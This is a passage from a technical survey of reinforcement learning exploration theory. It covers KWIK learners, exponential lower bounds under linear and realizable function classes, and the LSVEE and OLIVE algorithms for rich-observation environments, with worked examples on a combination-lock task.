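Li and colleagues illustrate the difference with a small road network. Every road has three known features, and its cost is a weighted sum of them with unknown weights. The agent drives one of three routes, at a cost of 13. The weights 1, 1 and 1 fit all the costs it has seen and predict a cost of 14 for each of the other two routes, so an agent that trusts the fit drives the same route forever, even though one of the others actually costs 12. A KWIK learner checks whether the features of each untried road are a linear combination of features it has already seen. If they are, it calculates the cost. Otherwise it outputs "I don't know", the agent provisionally assumes that the road has zero cost, and it soon tries the route that costs 12.

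Such a learner can replace the table of known states in R-MAX. Before planning, the agent queries the learner about the effect of each action in each state. If the learner returns a prediction, the agent puts it into its model, and if the learner returns "I don't know", the agent keeps R-MAX's optimistic entry. As before, the best plan is either nearly optimal or likely to reach such an entry, and each time the agent reaches one, the learner gets a new training example. This can happen at most B times, so B replaces R-MAX's S·A·m, and the number of states need not be small. The agent must still be able to plan in the resulting model.

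Li and colleagues list several classes for which B is small:

| What the learner has to predict | Largest number of "don't know" answers |
|---|---|
| Any function on X inputs, without noise | X |
| One of \|F\| candidate functions, without noise | \|F\| − 1 |
| The probability that a coin lands heads | ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) |
| A linear function of d numbers, without noise | d |
| A linear function of d numbers, with noise | of order d³/ε⁴, up to logarithms |

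The method for a finite set F of candidate functions keeps every function that agrees with the data so far. If all of them give the same output, the learner predicts it. If they differ, the learner answers "I don't know" and is then shown the correct output, which rules out at least one of them. In one example, a bar has 20 regulars, one of whom starts a fight whenever he is there without another regular, the peacemaker. There are 2^20 possible groups of guests but only 20 · 19 = 380 possible pairs of instigator and peacemaker, so the learner answers "I don't know" at most 379 times and correctly predicts whether there will be a fight on every other evening.

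The set of states can even be infinite if the dynamics are linear. If a robot's next position and speed are linear functions of its current position, speed and motor command, the agent can predict states far from any it has seen, without a measure of distance between states. For noisy data and ε = 0.1, the bound is of order 2 million with six inputs, but of order 10^15 with the 7,056 pixels of an image as inputs. The next image is also rarely a linear function of the current one.

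KWIK learners can also be combined. A table of learners, each estimating the bias of one coin, learns transitions the way R-MAX does, and one such table per state variable learns them the way factored E3 does. To also learn which variables each variable depends on (its parents), the agent runs a learner for each possible set of parents and discards those that predict worse.

### One hidden input

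For other classes, B is enormous even though ordinary learning is easy. One example is the class of functions on n bits that are 1 at a single hidden input and 0 everywhere else. Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, point out that a KWIK learner may have to answer "I don't know" 2^n − 1 times on this class, which is 1,048,575 times for n = 20. An adversary presents the inputs one by one and labels each of them 0. Every untried input could still be the hidden one, so the learner can never safely predict 0.

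Supervised learning needs at most about n/ε examples, because there are 2^n candidates and the logarithm of that number is proportional to n. For n = 20 and ε = δ = 0.05, the earlier formula gives 338 examples. A learner that predicts 0 until it sees a 1 needs only 60. It does badly only if the hidden input makes up more than 5 per cent of the cases, and then the input would have appeared among the 60 examples with a probability above 95 per cent.

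The two counts differ so much because a KWIK learner has to be right about every input, while a supervised learner has to be right about most of the inputs that actually occur. The appropriate standard depends on the environment. If the agent can type any 20-bit code and one code opens a safe, it may have to try about a million codes, and no other way of learning would help. Suppose instead that the 20 bits are flickering pixels, and that pressing a button earns a reward only when one particular pattern is on the screen. That pattern appears about once in a million episodes, so an agent that never pressed the button would lose almost nothing. A KWIK-based agent would still press it at every new pattern, because each might be the rewarded one.

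The problem also arises in natural classes of functions. Li and colleagues mention rules that require several yes-or-no conditions to hold together. A learner that is allowed to make mistakes can learn such a rule over n conditions with n + 1 mistakes, but a KWIK learner may need on the order of 2^(n/2) "don't know" answers, which is about 10^15 for n = 100. Neural networks have the same problem. A single artificial neuron that adds up weighted pixels and switches on above a threshold can be set to respond to exactly one black-and-white picture. Any class of networks that can compute all such neurons therefore contains every function with one hidden input, and its KWIK bound is at least 2^n − 1 for pictures with n pixels.

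Krishnamurthy, Agarwal and Langford (2016), in *PAC Reinforcement Learning with Rich Observations*, raise this objection to an earlier exploration result that assumed a KWIK learner, saying that such a learner "cannot exist even for simple problems". They are right about learners with a useful bound for classes like these, but the claim is too strong if taken literally, because eliminating candidates works for every finite class when there is no noise.

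Allowing a learner a few mistakes can greatly reduce its "don't know" answers, but this relies on feedback that an exploring agent doesn't always get. Sayedi and colleagues show that with one mistake, the number of "don't know" answers for |F| candidates falls from |F| − 1 to about √(2|F|), which is 1,448 for 2^20 candidates. For a single hidden input it falls to zero, because the learner predicts 0 until it is wrong once. In their setting the learner sees the correct answer after every prediction, whereas an exploring agent sees only the results of the actions it takes. If its model wrongly predicts a reward, the agent goes there and discovers the error. If the model wrongly predicts that a safe is empty, the agent has no reason to open it and may never correct the mistake.

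### Choosing among abstractions supplied in advance

Instead of naming the variables, a designer could supply several candidate state abstractions, which map each observation to one of a small number of abstract states. For a game screen, one candidate might keep the characters' positions and drop the score, and another might keep only the player's position. If at least one candidate preserves everything that matters, the agent could run R-MAX on that candidate's abstract states, but it must first find out which candidate that is.

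The method that Li and colleagues use to choose among sets of parents indicates the cost. It runs one KWIK learner per candidate and answers "I don't know" whenever one of them does or whenever two predictions clearly differ. In the second case it records the squared errors of both and eventually eliminates the worse one. For k candidates with individual bounds B₁ to Bₖ, the total is of order

(k/ε²) · ln(k/δ) + B₁ + … + Bₖ,

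where each learner has to be somewhat more accurate than it would be on its own. The cost grows at least in proportion to k. That is acceptable for ten candidates. If the candidates are all the ways of keeping some of 20 pixels and ignoring the rest, k is 2^20, and the agent is no better off than if it treated every picture as a state. For 7,056 pixels, k is about 10^2,124. Supervised learning can choose among that many functions with about 98,000 noise-free examples at ε = δ = 0.05, because its cost grows with the logarithm of k.

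The logarithm depends on testing all candidates on the same random examples, so that one batch can eliminate most of the bad ones. In exploration, two abstractions may disagree only in a part of the environment that takes a long plan to reach, and reaching it may rule out just one of them. Each candidate also has its own table to fill.

The candidates must also predict the same quantity, or their errors cannot be compared. Sets of parents meet this condition because they all predict the next value of the same variable, but abstractions that predict their own next abstract state do not. For example, an abstraction that maps every image to a single state predicts the next state perfectly but is useless. Comparing predicted rewards would reveal this problem in many environments, but not in a lock that the agent has not opened yet.

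Krishnamurthy and colleagues note that most sample complexity results do not extend to searching over large sets of abstractions. They add that an environment with few latent states need not have a small abstraction that is easy to find. For example, an environment could be a single room in which every picture shows a sign, in one of countless designs, that indicates the right action. This environment has only one latent state, but an abstraction with one state would discard the signs. A useful abstraction would have to group the pictures by the right action, so finding it would amount to learning the optimal policy.

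## Is a function class that generalises across images enough?

Instead of using tables or abstractions, an agent could fit a regression model, such as a neural network, that predicts the value of each action directly from the image. Supervised learning handles images this way, and the number of examples it needs grows only with log |F|, where F is the function class. In reinforcement learning, the same approach can need a number of episodes exponential in the horizon, even if F contains the correct function.

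### Trees of action sequences

Some methods need a number of samples that does not depend on the number of states, S, but grows quickly with the horizon, H. *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes* (Kearns, Mansour and Ng, 2002) describes a planner that uses a simulator to draw a next state and a reward for any state and action. To choose an action, the planner draws C outcomes of each action in the current state, then C outcomes of each action in each resulting state, and so on for H steps. It then works back from the last step, averaging over the C outcomes of each action and giving each state the value of its best action. C does not depend on S because the planner estimates only an average at each branch, much as Delayed Q-learning does.

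In the flickering lock with 20 random pixels, the complete look-ahead tree has about 10^126 paths, one for each combination of actions and pictures. Sparse sampling can use C = 1 here because all pictures of a state have the same value, so the planner has to search only the sequences of actions. There are 4^20, or about 1.1 × 10^12, sequences of twenty actions, and the search takes about 1.5 × 10^12 simulator calls, including those for shorter sequences. If the environment were noisy enough to require C = 10, the tree would have 40^20, or about 10^32, paths.

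*Approximate Planning in Large POMDPs via Reusable Trajectories* (Kearns, Mansour and Ng, 1999) uses similar trees to pick a good policy from a class Π. Each tree contains an outcome for every action sequence, so every policy in Π follows a path through it, and the rewards on that path are what the policy would have earned. Because the same trees can be used to evaluate every policy, the number of trees needed grows only with log |Π|. About 3,500 trees are enough for a million policies with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, but for a 20-step problem with 4 actions, each tree again takes 1.5 × 10^12 simulator calls.

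Monte Carlo tree search, the planning method used by the first Go programs to beat professional players, spends most of its simulated episodes on branches that have done well so far. In the lock no branch does well until one simulated episode succeeds, so the search has nothing to guide it and must on average try half of the 4^20 sequences. It could save effort by recognising states it has already met, but no state recurs when the observations are camera images. Weisz, Szepesvári and György (2021) point out in *TensorPlan and the Few Actions Lower Bound for Planning in MDPs* that any planner, not just tree search, needs on the order of A^H simulator queries in the worst case if the number of states is unbounded.

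Without a simulator, an agent that wants to estimate the value of every policy in Π can play at random and reweight the results, use a tabular method, or test the policies one by one. According to *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (Krishnamurthy, Li and Sekhari, 2025), the number of samples needed can be as high as the smallest of A^H, S·A and |Π|, where S counts observations. All three are impractically large for an agent that sees 84 × 84 images and chooses among the policies a neural network can represent, and only a number of samples on the order of log |Π| would be practical.

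### A correct class and an uninformative screen

Krishnamurthy and colleagues proved in 2016 that two natural assumptions about the class do not, on their own, reduce the number of episodes needed from A^H. Both proofs use the same family of environments, a noisy version of the lock with the blank screen. At each step h there is a good state and a bad state, and both produce the same observation, which shows only the step number. One secret sequence of H actions keeps the agent in the good states, and any wrong action moves it to the bad ones for the rest of the episode. The only reward, either 0 or 1, comes at the end. It is 1 with probability 1/2 + ε after the full secret sequence and with probability 1/2 after any other.

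What the agent sees before the end of an episode doesn't depend on its actions, so each episode gives it only one coin flip, for one complete action sequence. This makes the problem a bandit with A^H levers, one of which is better than the rest by ε. By the standard lower bound for bandits, an algorithm needs on the order of A^H/ε² episodes to identify this lever with probability above 2/3. With the proof's constant of 1/72, that is about 1.5 × 10^12 episodes for 20 steps, 4 actions and ε = 0.1.

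In the first result, the learner receives a class of memoryless policies, which choose an action from the current observation alone. With H possible observations there are A^H such policies, and one of them is optimal. For 20 steps and 4 actions, ln |Π| is about 28, so a supervised learner could choose from a class of this size with about 600 noise-free examples. The learner does not receive a class of value functions that contains the optimal one. The optimal value function here cannot depend on the current observation alone, because the same screen at step 7 has value 1/2 + ε if the agent is in the good state and 1/2 if it is in the bad one.

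In the second result, the learner does receive a class that contains the optimal value function Q⋆. Each function in the class corresponds to one action sequence and predicts 1/2 + ε if the agent's actions so far match that sequence, and 1/2 otherwise. These functions depend on the agent's whole history, so the assumption that the current observation is enough no longer holds. The number of samples required is again of order A^H/ε².

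In the flickering lock, both premises can hold at once, since every picture shows whether the agent is alive. But they do not guarantee sample-efficient learning. Suppose the screen displays the complete list of past actions. The environment is then a fully observed MDP, the optimal value is a function of the current screen, and the class contains it. The learner must still find one action sequence among A^H. Unlike the lock, this environment has a separate state for every sequence of past actions. The same 2016 paper gives an algorithm that needs only polynomially many episodes when both premises hold, the environment has few latent states, and its transitions are deterministic.

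### Linear value functions

The candidate functions in these proofs have almost nothing in common, so an episode that rules out one of them gives little information about the others. A more structured class might avoid this problem. The simplest is the linear class, which uses a feature map, such as the last layer of a trained network, to turn each state-action pair into d numbers. The value is a weighted sum of these numbers, with unknown weights. Regression needs only about d noise-free examples to find the weights.

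Zheng Wen and Benjamin Van Roy showed in 2013 that exact linearity of Q⋆ is enough for sample-efficient exploration when the environment has no randomness. Their agent acts on the most optimistic weights that fit its data. If an episode's return matches the prediction from those weights, the episode was optimal. If it doesn't, the earlier data did not determine the result, so the result removes one dimension from the set of possible weights. This can happen at most d times, where d is the number of weights.

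The guarantee breaks down when linearity is only approximate. *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) shows this with a binary tree in which a single state at the bottom gives a reward. Each state is assigned a random feature vector of length 1. In high dimensions such vectors are almost perpendicular, so if the weights equal the rewarding state's vector, the linear prediction is 1 at that state and close to 0 everywhere else. With an error of δ = 0.1 and a horizon of 100 steps, about 111,000 features are enough to describe some 10^30 states this way, ignoring constants. An agent that has tried a billion of those states without finding the reward still cannot tell where it is, because the vectors of the untried states are nearly perpendicular to those of the states it has tried.

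In this construction the agent even knows the transition rule and can reach any state at the bottom of the tree. Only the reward is unknown. Du and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the choice of data, because regression would work if the agent knew which states to sample. Another of their lower bounds makes an assumption about policies instead of values, namely that a linear rule separates the best action from the other by a clear margin in every state. The agent still needs exponentially many samples. Polynomially many expert demonstrations would be enough, because the expert would visit the states the agent needs to sample.

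Even if Q⋆ is exactly linear, noise can still hide the weights. *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions* (Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári, 2020) constructs an environment with deterministic transitions and random rewards only at the last step. One hidden action is best in every state. Its advantage is tiny at the last step and grows by a factor of (1 − γ)/(2γ) with each step back toward the start, where γ is the largest overlap between the features of two actions. For γ = 0.1 the factor is 4.5, or about 2.6 × 10^12 over 19 steps. An advantage of 0.25 at step 1 is then about 10^-13 at step 20, far too small to measure. The planner can find the hidden action only by trying it, and the number of actions is exponential in d.

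The exponential number of actions does not explain the cost, because regression on d features needs few examples however many inputs there are. The 2021 paper on TensorPlan also showed that when the number of actions grows only like the smaller of d^(1/4) and √H, the cost is already exponential in that quantity. If the number of actions is fixed, the cost is polynomial when the optimal state values V⋆ are linear, or when Q⋆ is linear and transitions are deterministic. The paper left open the case of a linear Q⋆ with random transitions.

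The tiny advantage at the last step suggests also assuming that the best action beats the second-best by a constant in every state. With a simulator, which lets the agent start at the last step, this assumption makes the problem solvable with polynomially many samples. Wang, Wang and Kakade (2021), in *An Exponential Lower Bound for Linearly-Realizable MDPs with Constant Suboptimality Gap*, proved that the assumption does not help an agent that has to play from the start of each episode. In their environment, every action leads with probability at least 1/2 to a state where the episode is effectively over. The agent gets information about the hidden best action only by trying it or by surviving to the last step. For H = 20, it survives that long at most once in about 524,000 episodes.

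| Lower bound | What is linear in the features | What else holds | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues, values | the Q-values of every policy, up to an error δ of order √(H/d) | no randomness, known transitions, 2 actions | min(2^H, e^(dδ²/16)) episodes |
| Du and colleagues, policies | the optimal policy, exactly, with a margin | no randomness, known transitions, 2 actions | min(2^H, 2^d) episodes |
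| Weisz and colleagues (2020) | Q⋆, exactly | simulator for any state, deterministic transitions, exponentially many actions | min(e^Ω(d), 2^H) queries |
| Weisz and colleagues (2021) | Q⋆ or V⋆, exactly | simulator for any state, deterministic transitions, at least min(d^(1/4), √H) actions | 2^Ω(min(d^(1/4), √H)) queries |
| Wang, Wang and Kakade | Q⋆, exactly | constant gap between best and second-best action, no simulator, exponentially many actions | 2^Ω(min(d, H)) episodes |

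These bounds omit constants, and Ω(x) means at least a constant times x. All of them also apply to larger classes such as networks, because networks can compute linear functions.

### When only a policy class is available

In agnostic learning, the learner receives a class Π of policies and only has to come within ε of the best one in Π, even if that policy is poor. Li's thesis, *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025), looks for a reinforcement learning counterpart to the nearly complete theory of learnability in supervised classification. In classification, a class is learnable exactly when its VC dimension, a measure of its capacity, is finite, and the learner can simply pick the candidate with the fewest errors on its data.

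With a simulator, the number of samples that a policy class Π needs in the worst case grows with its spanning capacity, which is the largest coverability that Π has in any environment. Coverability in a given environment is the smallest C such that, at each step, some distribution over observations gives every observation at least 1/C of the probability that any policy in Π gives it. Spanning capacity is exponential in H for many useful classes, including linear policies, because the policies in such a class can together reach exponentially many leaves of a tree-shaped environment.

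This is a worst case over environments, and a lock is much simpler than a tree. At each step its observations come from only two states, alive and dead, and a distribution that draws half its observations from each state has C = 2. Krishnamurthy, Li and Sekhari proved that no algorithm can adapt the number of samples it needs to the coverability of its environment, even with a simulator. Their rich-observation lock has H steps and 2 actions, and the class Π consists of the 2^H fixed action sequences. At each step there are 2^H pictures of the alive state and 2^(2H) of the dead one. For H = 20 that is about a million against a trillion, so if the learner queries the simulator on a picture it has not reached by playing, the picture almost certainly shows the dead state. The number of queries needed again grows exponentially with H.

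In the flickering lock, one part of the picture shows whether the agent is alive, so a modest class of functions could contain the rule. Here, however, pictures are assigned to the two states arbitrarily. A class guaranteed to contain the optimal value function would need a candidate for every possible assignment, so log |F| would be exponential in H. The result therefore does not contradict an earlier theorem cited in the paper, which shows that a learner needs a number of samples polynomial in the coverability and log |F| if it can return to states it has visited and has a class containing Q⋆.

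A practical way around the difficulty is to start episodes partway through, as robotics simulators often allow. Suppose that, for any step, the learner can draw starting states from a distribution that covers the states the policies in Π visit. Policy Search by Dynamic Programming (PSDP) learns what to do at the last step first, then at the step before it, and so on. For each step, it starts episodes from that step's distribution and follows what it has already learned for the later steps. PSDP needs polynomially many episodes if Π is complete, meaning that for every policy in Π, the class also contains the policy that takes the best action now, given that the original policy is followed afterwards.

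Without completeness, the same 2025 paper proves an exponential lower bound for every algorithm. The construction adds decoy states that the agent can never reach from the true start. A reset leads to an alive state with probability 1/4, a decoy with probability 1/4 and a dead state with probability 1/2. The secret action sequence gives a reward of 1 from an alive state and 0 from a decoy, and changing its last action swaps these rewards. Dead states give a reward of 1 with probability 1/2. Every fixed action sequence therefore has exactly a 1/2 probability of a reward of 1 after a reset, so episodes that begin with a reset give the learner no information about the secret sequence.

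This trick depends on Π lacking the optimal policy, since the best last action differs between decoys and alive states and a fixed action sequence can't end with both. Li (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Policy Learning with μ-Resets*, showed that even when Π contains the optimal policy and the reset distribution covers every possible policy to within a factor of 4, the number of samples needed can still be exponential in H. Li's construction places another lock in the second half of each episode, which hides the rewards that a learner working backwards would need.

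A stronger condition reduces the number of episodes needed, though not to a polynomial. If the reset distribution gives every observation at least 1/C of the probability that any single transition gives it, then about (A·C)^(2√H) episodes are enough, and for constant A and C no algorithm can avoid an exponent of order √H. Li's algorithm modifies PSDP, whose error can grow by a factor of C at every step. Li's version learns in blocks of √H steps by random play, so errors multiply only between blocks. For A = 4, C = 8 and H = 20, the formula gives about 3 × 10^13 episodes, more than the 4^20 (about 10^12) for plain random play. At H = 100 it gives about 10^30, compared with 10^60 for random play.

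Krishnamurthy, Li and Sekhari obtained polynomial sample complexity by combining the two kinds of access, so that the learner can both draw starting points from a covering distribution and return to the same observation any number of times. At the last step, the learner tries each action repeatedly from one image to estimate the reward each action gives there. It can then group images with similar rewards and repeat the comparison one step earlier. The theorem allows any policy class Π, but it requires a Block MDP, an environment with few latent states in which each observation can come from only one of them. The sample complexity is polynomial in the number of latent states.

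An agent with a camera in the physical world usually has neither kind of reset. For such an agent, the tree that displays its own history meets every reasonable condition on the function class: the class is finite and contains the optimal value function, which needs only the current observation. A polynomial guarantee cannot rest on those conditions alone, because it would also apply to the tree, where it is false. It must also assume something about the environment, for instance that a small number of latent states generate its images.

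## What structure in the environment lets exploration ignore the number of images?

Krishnamurthy and colleagues' 2016 algorithm avoids their exponential lower bounds by assuming that the environment has at most M latent states at each step. Each latent state produces images from its own distribution, and the latent state and the action determine the next latent state. M is 2 in the flickering lock, but it grows exponentially with the horizon in the tree that displays its own history.

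Krishnamurthy and colleagues use the term contextual decision process for any task in which an agent chooses actions based on rich observations. Jiang and colleagues formally define it as a set of contexts, a set of actions, a horizon, and a rule that gives the probabilities of the next reward and context from everything that has happened so far in the episode. A context is whatever the agent bases its decision on, such as the state of an MDP, the last four frames of a game, or the whole history. This definition excludes almost nothing, so any guarantee requires further assumptions.

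### LSVEE: few latent states and no randomness in the transitions

The 2016 paper makes three assumptions:

- **Memoryless values.** The optimal value of an action depends only on the current picture. If two latent states can produce the same picture, Q⋆ must be the same in both.
- **Realizability.** The function class F contains Q⋆.
- **Deterministic transitions.** The same action in the same latent state always leads to the same next latent state.

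The first holds automatically if each picture can come from only one latent state, as in the flickering lock. Determinism lets the agent return to a latent state by repeating the actions that led there. It gets a fresh picture each time, so it can collect many pictures of one latent state without knowing which state it is.

The algorithm, Least Squares Value Elimination by Exploration (LSVEE), keeps a set of candidate functions and searches the tree of action sequences depth first. At the end of each sequence it runs a consensus test, in which it collects images and averages the value that each remaining candidate predicts for them. If the averages agree to within a small tolerance, they must all be nearly right, because Q⋆ is among the candidates, and the search goes no deeper. If they differ, the search moves on to the states one action further and returns once the averages agree for all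 of those. The agent then tries random actions in the current state and eliminates every candidate whose predictions fit badly with the reward plus the agreed value of the next state. The averages of the remaining candidates then agree for the current state too.

Two action sequences that end in the same latent state produce pictures from the same distribution, so surviving candidates that agree after one sequence also agree after the other. LSVEE therefore runs the elimination step at most MH times in this search. In the flickering lock, the search might start with a sequence that takes a wrong action at step 1. It reaches the dead branch at step 20, eliminates the candidates that predict a reward there, and does the same at each earlier step as it backtracks. Later sequences that end in the dead branch pass the consensus test immediately. The search continues only through live pictures,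 and it learns at most 40 latent states, whereas a tabular method would have to learn 42 million pictures separately.

The search accurately estimates the optimal value at the start, but it doesn't necessarily produce a policy that achieves it. If the search skipped a state, the surviving functions can agree on its value but have different greedy actions there, some of them bad. LSVEE therefore adds an on-demand exploration phase, in which it picks a surviving function, plays its greedy policy, and compares the average return with the estimate. If the two match, it outputs the policy. If the return falls short, the policy must often visit states where LSVEE has not yet run the elimination step, so LSVEE restarts the search from the states along the paths it just played. Each failure adds at least one learned state, so there are at most MH failures.

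The total is at most

M·H⁶·A²/ε³ · log(|F|/δ) · log(1/δ) episodes,

up to further logarithms. The number of pictures does not appear. For the lock with ε = 0.1, the factors before the logarithms come to 2 × 10^12, about twice the average wait under random play. Krishnamurthy and colleagues note that problems with a single step need only A/ε² · log(|F|/δ) trials. The extra A in their bound comes from estimating the value of future states, and the extra 1/ε from finding states that LSVEE has not yet learned.

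### Average Bellman errors and their rank

If transitions are random, repeating a sequence of actions no longer brings the agent back to the same latent state. Jiang and colleagues dealt with this by testing candidates on the mixture of states that a policy reaches.

Let π_f be the greedy policy of a candidate f, which always takes the action that f rates highest. Suppose some policy π, called the roll-in policy, chooses the first h − 1 actions of an episode, and π_f chooses the next two. The average Bellman error of f at step h is then

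E(f, π, h) = the average of [ f(xₕ, aₕ) − rₕ − f(xₕ₊₁, aₕ₊₁) ],

where x stands for the picture, a for the action and r for the reward. It measures whether the value that f predicts at step h matches the next reward plus the value that f predicts one step later. For Q⋆ the error is zero under every roll-in policy, by the Bellman equation. Jiang and colleagues call a candidate valid if its error is zero at every step for the roll-in policy of every candidate in F.

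A valid candidate can still have a bad policy. Suppose one action always gives a reward of 0 and the other always gives a reward of 1. A function that predicts 0 for both is valid if it breaks ties in favour of the first action, because its policy then gets exactly the reward it predicts. The learner therefore looks for the valid candidate whose policy gets the most reward, which is Q⋆ if F contains it.

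For each step h, these errors form a matrix with one row for every candidate f and one column for every candidate f′ that supplies the roll-in policy. With a million candidates it has 10^12 entries. Its rank is the number of columns from which one can build all the others as weighted sums, and the Bellman rank is the largest rank among the H matrices. With M latent states per step, it is at most M, for the following reasons:

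1. The roll-in policy π_f′ leaves the agent in latent state s at step h with some probability p_f′(s). These are at most M numbers.
2. Given s, the picture comes from the distribution that belongs to s, whatever the agent did earlier. The policy π_f chooses its action from that picture alone. The reward, the next latent state, the next picture and the next action then follow without any further influence from f′.
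3. The average error that f makes from latent state s is therefore a number e_f(s), which depends only on f and s.
4. Averaging over the latent states gives E(f, π_f′, h) = Σ p_f′(s) · e_f(s), a sum with at most M terms.

Every column is therefore a weighted sum of the same M columns. The pictures affect only the numbers e_f(s), each an average over all pictures of one state. In the lock, suppose one policy is always alive at step 15, another is always dead, and a third, which reacts to the flickering pixels, is alive 30 per cent of the time. For every candidate, the error under the third policy is 0.3 times its error under the first plus 0.7 times its error under the second. The first two columns determine all the others, whether there are 20 flickering pixels or 1,000.

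Point 2 requires memoryless candidates. If f could use the history, its predictions would depend on the earlier actions of π_f′ even after s is fixed. The lock with the blank screen has only two latent states per step, but its optimal value function depends on past actions, so the argument does not cover it. A class of such functions can have an exponentially large rank. With memoryless candidates the rank is at most 2, but they cannot represent this lock's optimal values.

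### OLIVE

The algorithm of Jiang and colleagues, OLIVE (Optimism Led Iterative Value-function Elimination), uses pictures from the first step to estimate the total reward that each candidate predicts for its own policy. It then repeats three steps:

1. Pick the survivor that predicts the highest reward, play its greedy policy for a batch of episodes, and estimate its average Bellman error at every step.
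2. If the errors add up to less than about ε, stop and output this policy.
3. Otherwise, choose a step h with a large error. Play the same policy for a larger batch, but with a random action at step h. Eliminate every survivor whose average Bellman error at step h is too far from zero on these data.

Because the action is random, OLIVE can test all survivors on one batch. It tests each survivor on the episodes in which the random action matches the survivor's choice, about one in A. The batch size therefore grows in proportion to A but only with the logarithm of |F|, as in supervised learning.

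The stopping rule relies on the fact that the reward a candidate predicts, minus the reward its policy earns, equals the sum of its average Bellman errors under its own policy. The predictions for later steps cancel in this sum, leaving only the first prediction and the rewards. Since Q⋆ always survives, the most optimistic survivor predicts at least the optimal value. If its errors are small, its policy earns nearly what it predicts and is therefore nearly optimal. Otherwise, at least one step has an error of at least ε/(2H), and OLIVE has found data showing that the candidate is wrong. R-MAX works in much the same way, but it is optimistic about individual state-action pairs rather than whole value functions.

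The Bellman rank limits how often this can happen. Without sampling noise, if OLIVE used the policy of f₁ in an earlier round that eliminated candidates at step h, every survivor g satisfies Σ p_f₁(s) · e_g(s) = 0. If g becomes the most optimistic survivor and has a nonzero error at step h under its own policy, the probabilities p_g can't be a weighted sum of those from the earlier rounds at step h, because the error would then be a weighted sum of zeros. At most M lists of M numbers can be linearly independent, so OLIVE needs at most M rounds for each step and MH in total. In the lock, this limit is two rounds per step. If the policy in the first round always arrives dead, OLIVE eliminates the candidates that overvalue dead pictures, and the policy in the second must have some chance of arriving alive.

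With a finite number of episodes, the survivors' errors are only close to zero. Jiang and colleagues handle this with a geometric argument, in which each round shrinks the region of possible error lists (e_f(s) for all s) to at most three fifths of its volume. This adds a logarithmic factor. For the lock with ε = 0.1, the limit rises from 40 rounds to about 660. Each round takes on the order of H²MA · log(|F|/δ)/ε² episodes, so the total is

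M²H³A · log(|F|/δ)/ε² episodes, up to further logarithms.

Jiang and colleagues also prove that any algorithm needs on the order of MAH/ε² episodes in the worst case, even if it observes the states directly. OLIVE thus needs about M·H²·log |F| times that many episodes. It also has to check the candidates one by one, which takes too long for large classes.

### From 20 irrelevant pixels to 1,000

To compare OLIVE with a tabular method on the flickering lock, we need a function class F. Suppose the learner knows that at each step one pixel shows whether the agent is alive and one action is correct. It does not know which pixel or action these are, or which colour means alive. With 20 irrelevant pixels, there are 21 · 2 · 4 = 168 possibilities for each step, so F has 168^20 candidates over the 20 steps. With 1,000 irrelevant pixels, there are 8,008 possibilities for each step.

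| | 20 irrelevant pixels | 1,000 irrelevant pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures per latent state | about 10^6 | about 10^301 |
| Tabular bound, SA/ε² | 1.7 × 10^10 | about 10^305 |
| ln \|F\| | 102 | 180 |
| OLIVE, M²H³A · ln(\|F\|/δ)/ε² | 1.4 × 10^9 | 2.3 × 10^9 |

The tabular bound grows by a factor of 2^980, or about 10^295, while OLIVE's grows by a factor of 1.7. Both bounds use ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05 and omit constants and further logarithmic factors.

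How fast OLIVE's bound grows depends on the class F. If each candidate has one weight per pixel, as a linear classifier does, ln |F| grows in proportion to the number of pixels, and the bound rises about 48-fold. If F must contain every way of dividing the pictures into live and dead ones, ln |F| grows in proportion to the number of pictures, and OLIVE is no better than a tabular method. The bound improves on the tabular one only because F encodes prior knowledge about what the relevant part of a picture might look like.

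OLIVE's bound is very loose in absolute terms. With the theorem's constants, it is about 10^14 episodes for 20 irrelevant pixels, a hundred times the average wait under random play. As with E3, the advantage appears in longer locks. At 40 steps, the bound is about 2 × 10^15 episodes, while the average wait under random play is about 10^24.

### Wider families of environments

**Low-rank and linear MDPs.** An environment can have a low Bellman rank without a small set of latent states. In a low-rank MDP, the probability of moving from picture x to picture x′ under action a is a sum of d products, φ₁(x, a)·μ₁(x′) + … + φ_d(x, a)·μ_d(x′). The lock has this form with d = 2, where the φ values are the probabilities of being alive or dead next, and the μ values are the probabilities of the picture x′ in each case. In a linear MDP, the learner knows the features φ, and the reward is also linear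 in them. *Provably Efficient Representation Learning for Low-Rank CMDPs* (2026) defines the usual low-rank setting, in which the learner has only a class of candidate feature maps that contains the true one. Linear transitions are a much stronger assumption than a linear Q⋆, because they make the expected next value of every function linear in φ. According to Steier, about d³H⁴/ε² episodes are enough when the features are known, whatever the number of actions. If the learner doesn't know the features, the number of episodes needed has to grow with the number of actions.

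**Bellman-eluder dimension.** The eluder dimension of a function class is the length of the longest sequence of inputs in which, for each input, some two functions in the class nearly agree on all earlier inputs but clearly differ on this one. *Bellman Eluder Dimension* (Jin, Liu and Miryoosefi, 2021) applies this idea to Bellman errors, replacing single inputs with the distributions of situations that policies produce. This generalises the counting argument behind OLIVE, and a Bellman rank of d implies a Bellman-eluder dimension of at most about d, up to a logarithm. The paper's algorithm, GOLF, needs about H²d · log |F|/ε² episodes, which grows linearly with the dimension, while OLIVE's bound grows quadratically. But GOLF requires completeness, which means that applying the right-hand side of the Bellman equation to any candidate must give a function that is also in the class. GOLF evaluates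 candidates by squared error, which includes the randomness of the next state as well as the candidate's own mistakes, and a complete class lets the learner estimate the random part and subtract it. Adding a candidate to the class can break completeness, though it never breaks realizability.

Factored MDPs show a gap in both measures. Their transition rules can be short while their value functions are arbitrarily complicated, so learners that use only value functions can need exponentially many episodes. *Bilinear Classes* (Du, Kakade and colleagues, 2021) therefore allows the candidates to be models of the environment as well as value functions. It requires that an inner product of two vectors bounds each candidate's Bellman error, and that data from one policy are enough to estimate this product for all candidates. The error measure used for the estimate can differ from the Bellman error.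 The framework covers factored MDPs and environments in which both Q⋆ and V⋆ are linear in known features. Linearity of both is enough for learning in polynomially many episodes, although a linear Q⋆ alone is not enough in general. Neither this framework nor the Bellman-eluder dimension contains the other, and Du and colleagues point out that some learnable problems, such as Wen and Van Roy's deterministic environments with a linear Q⋆, belong to neither.

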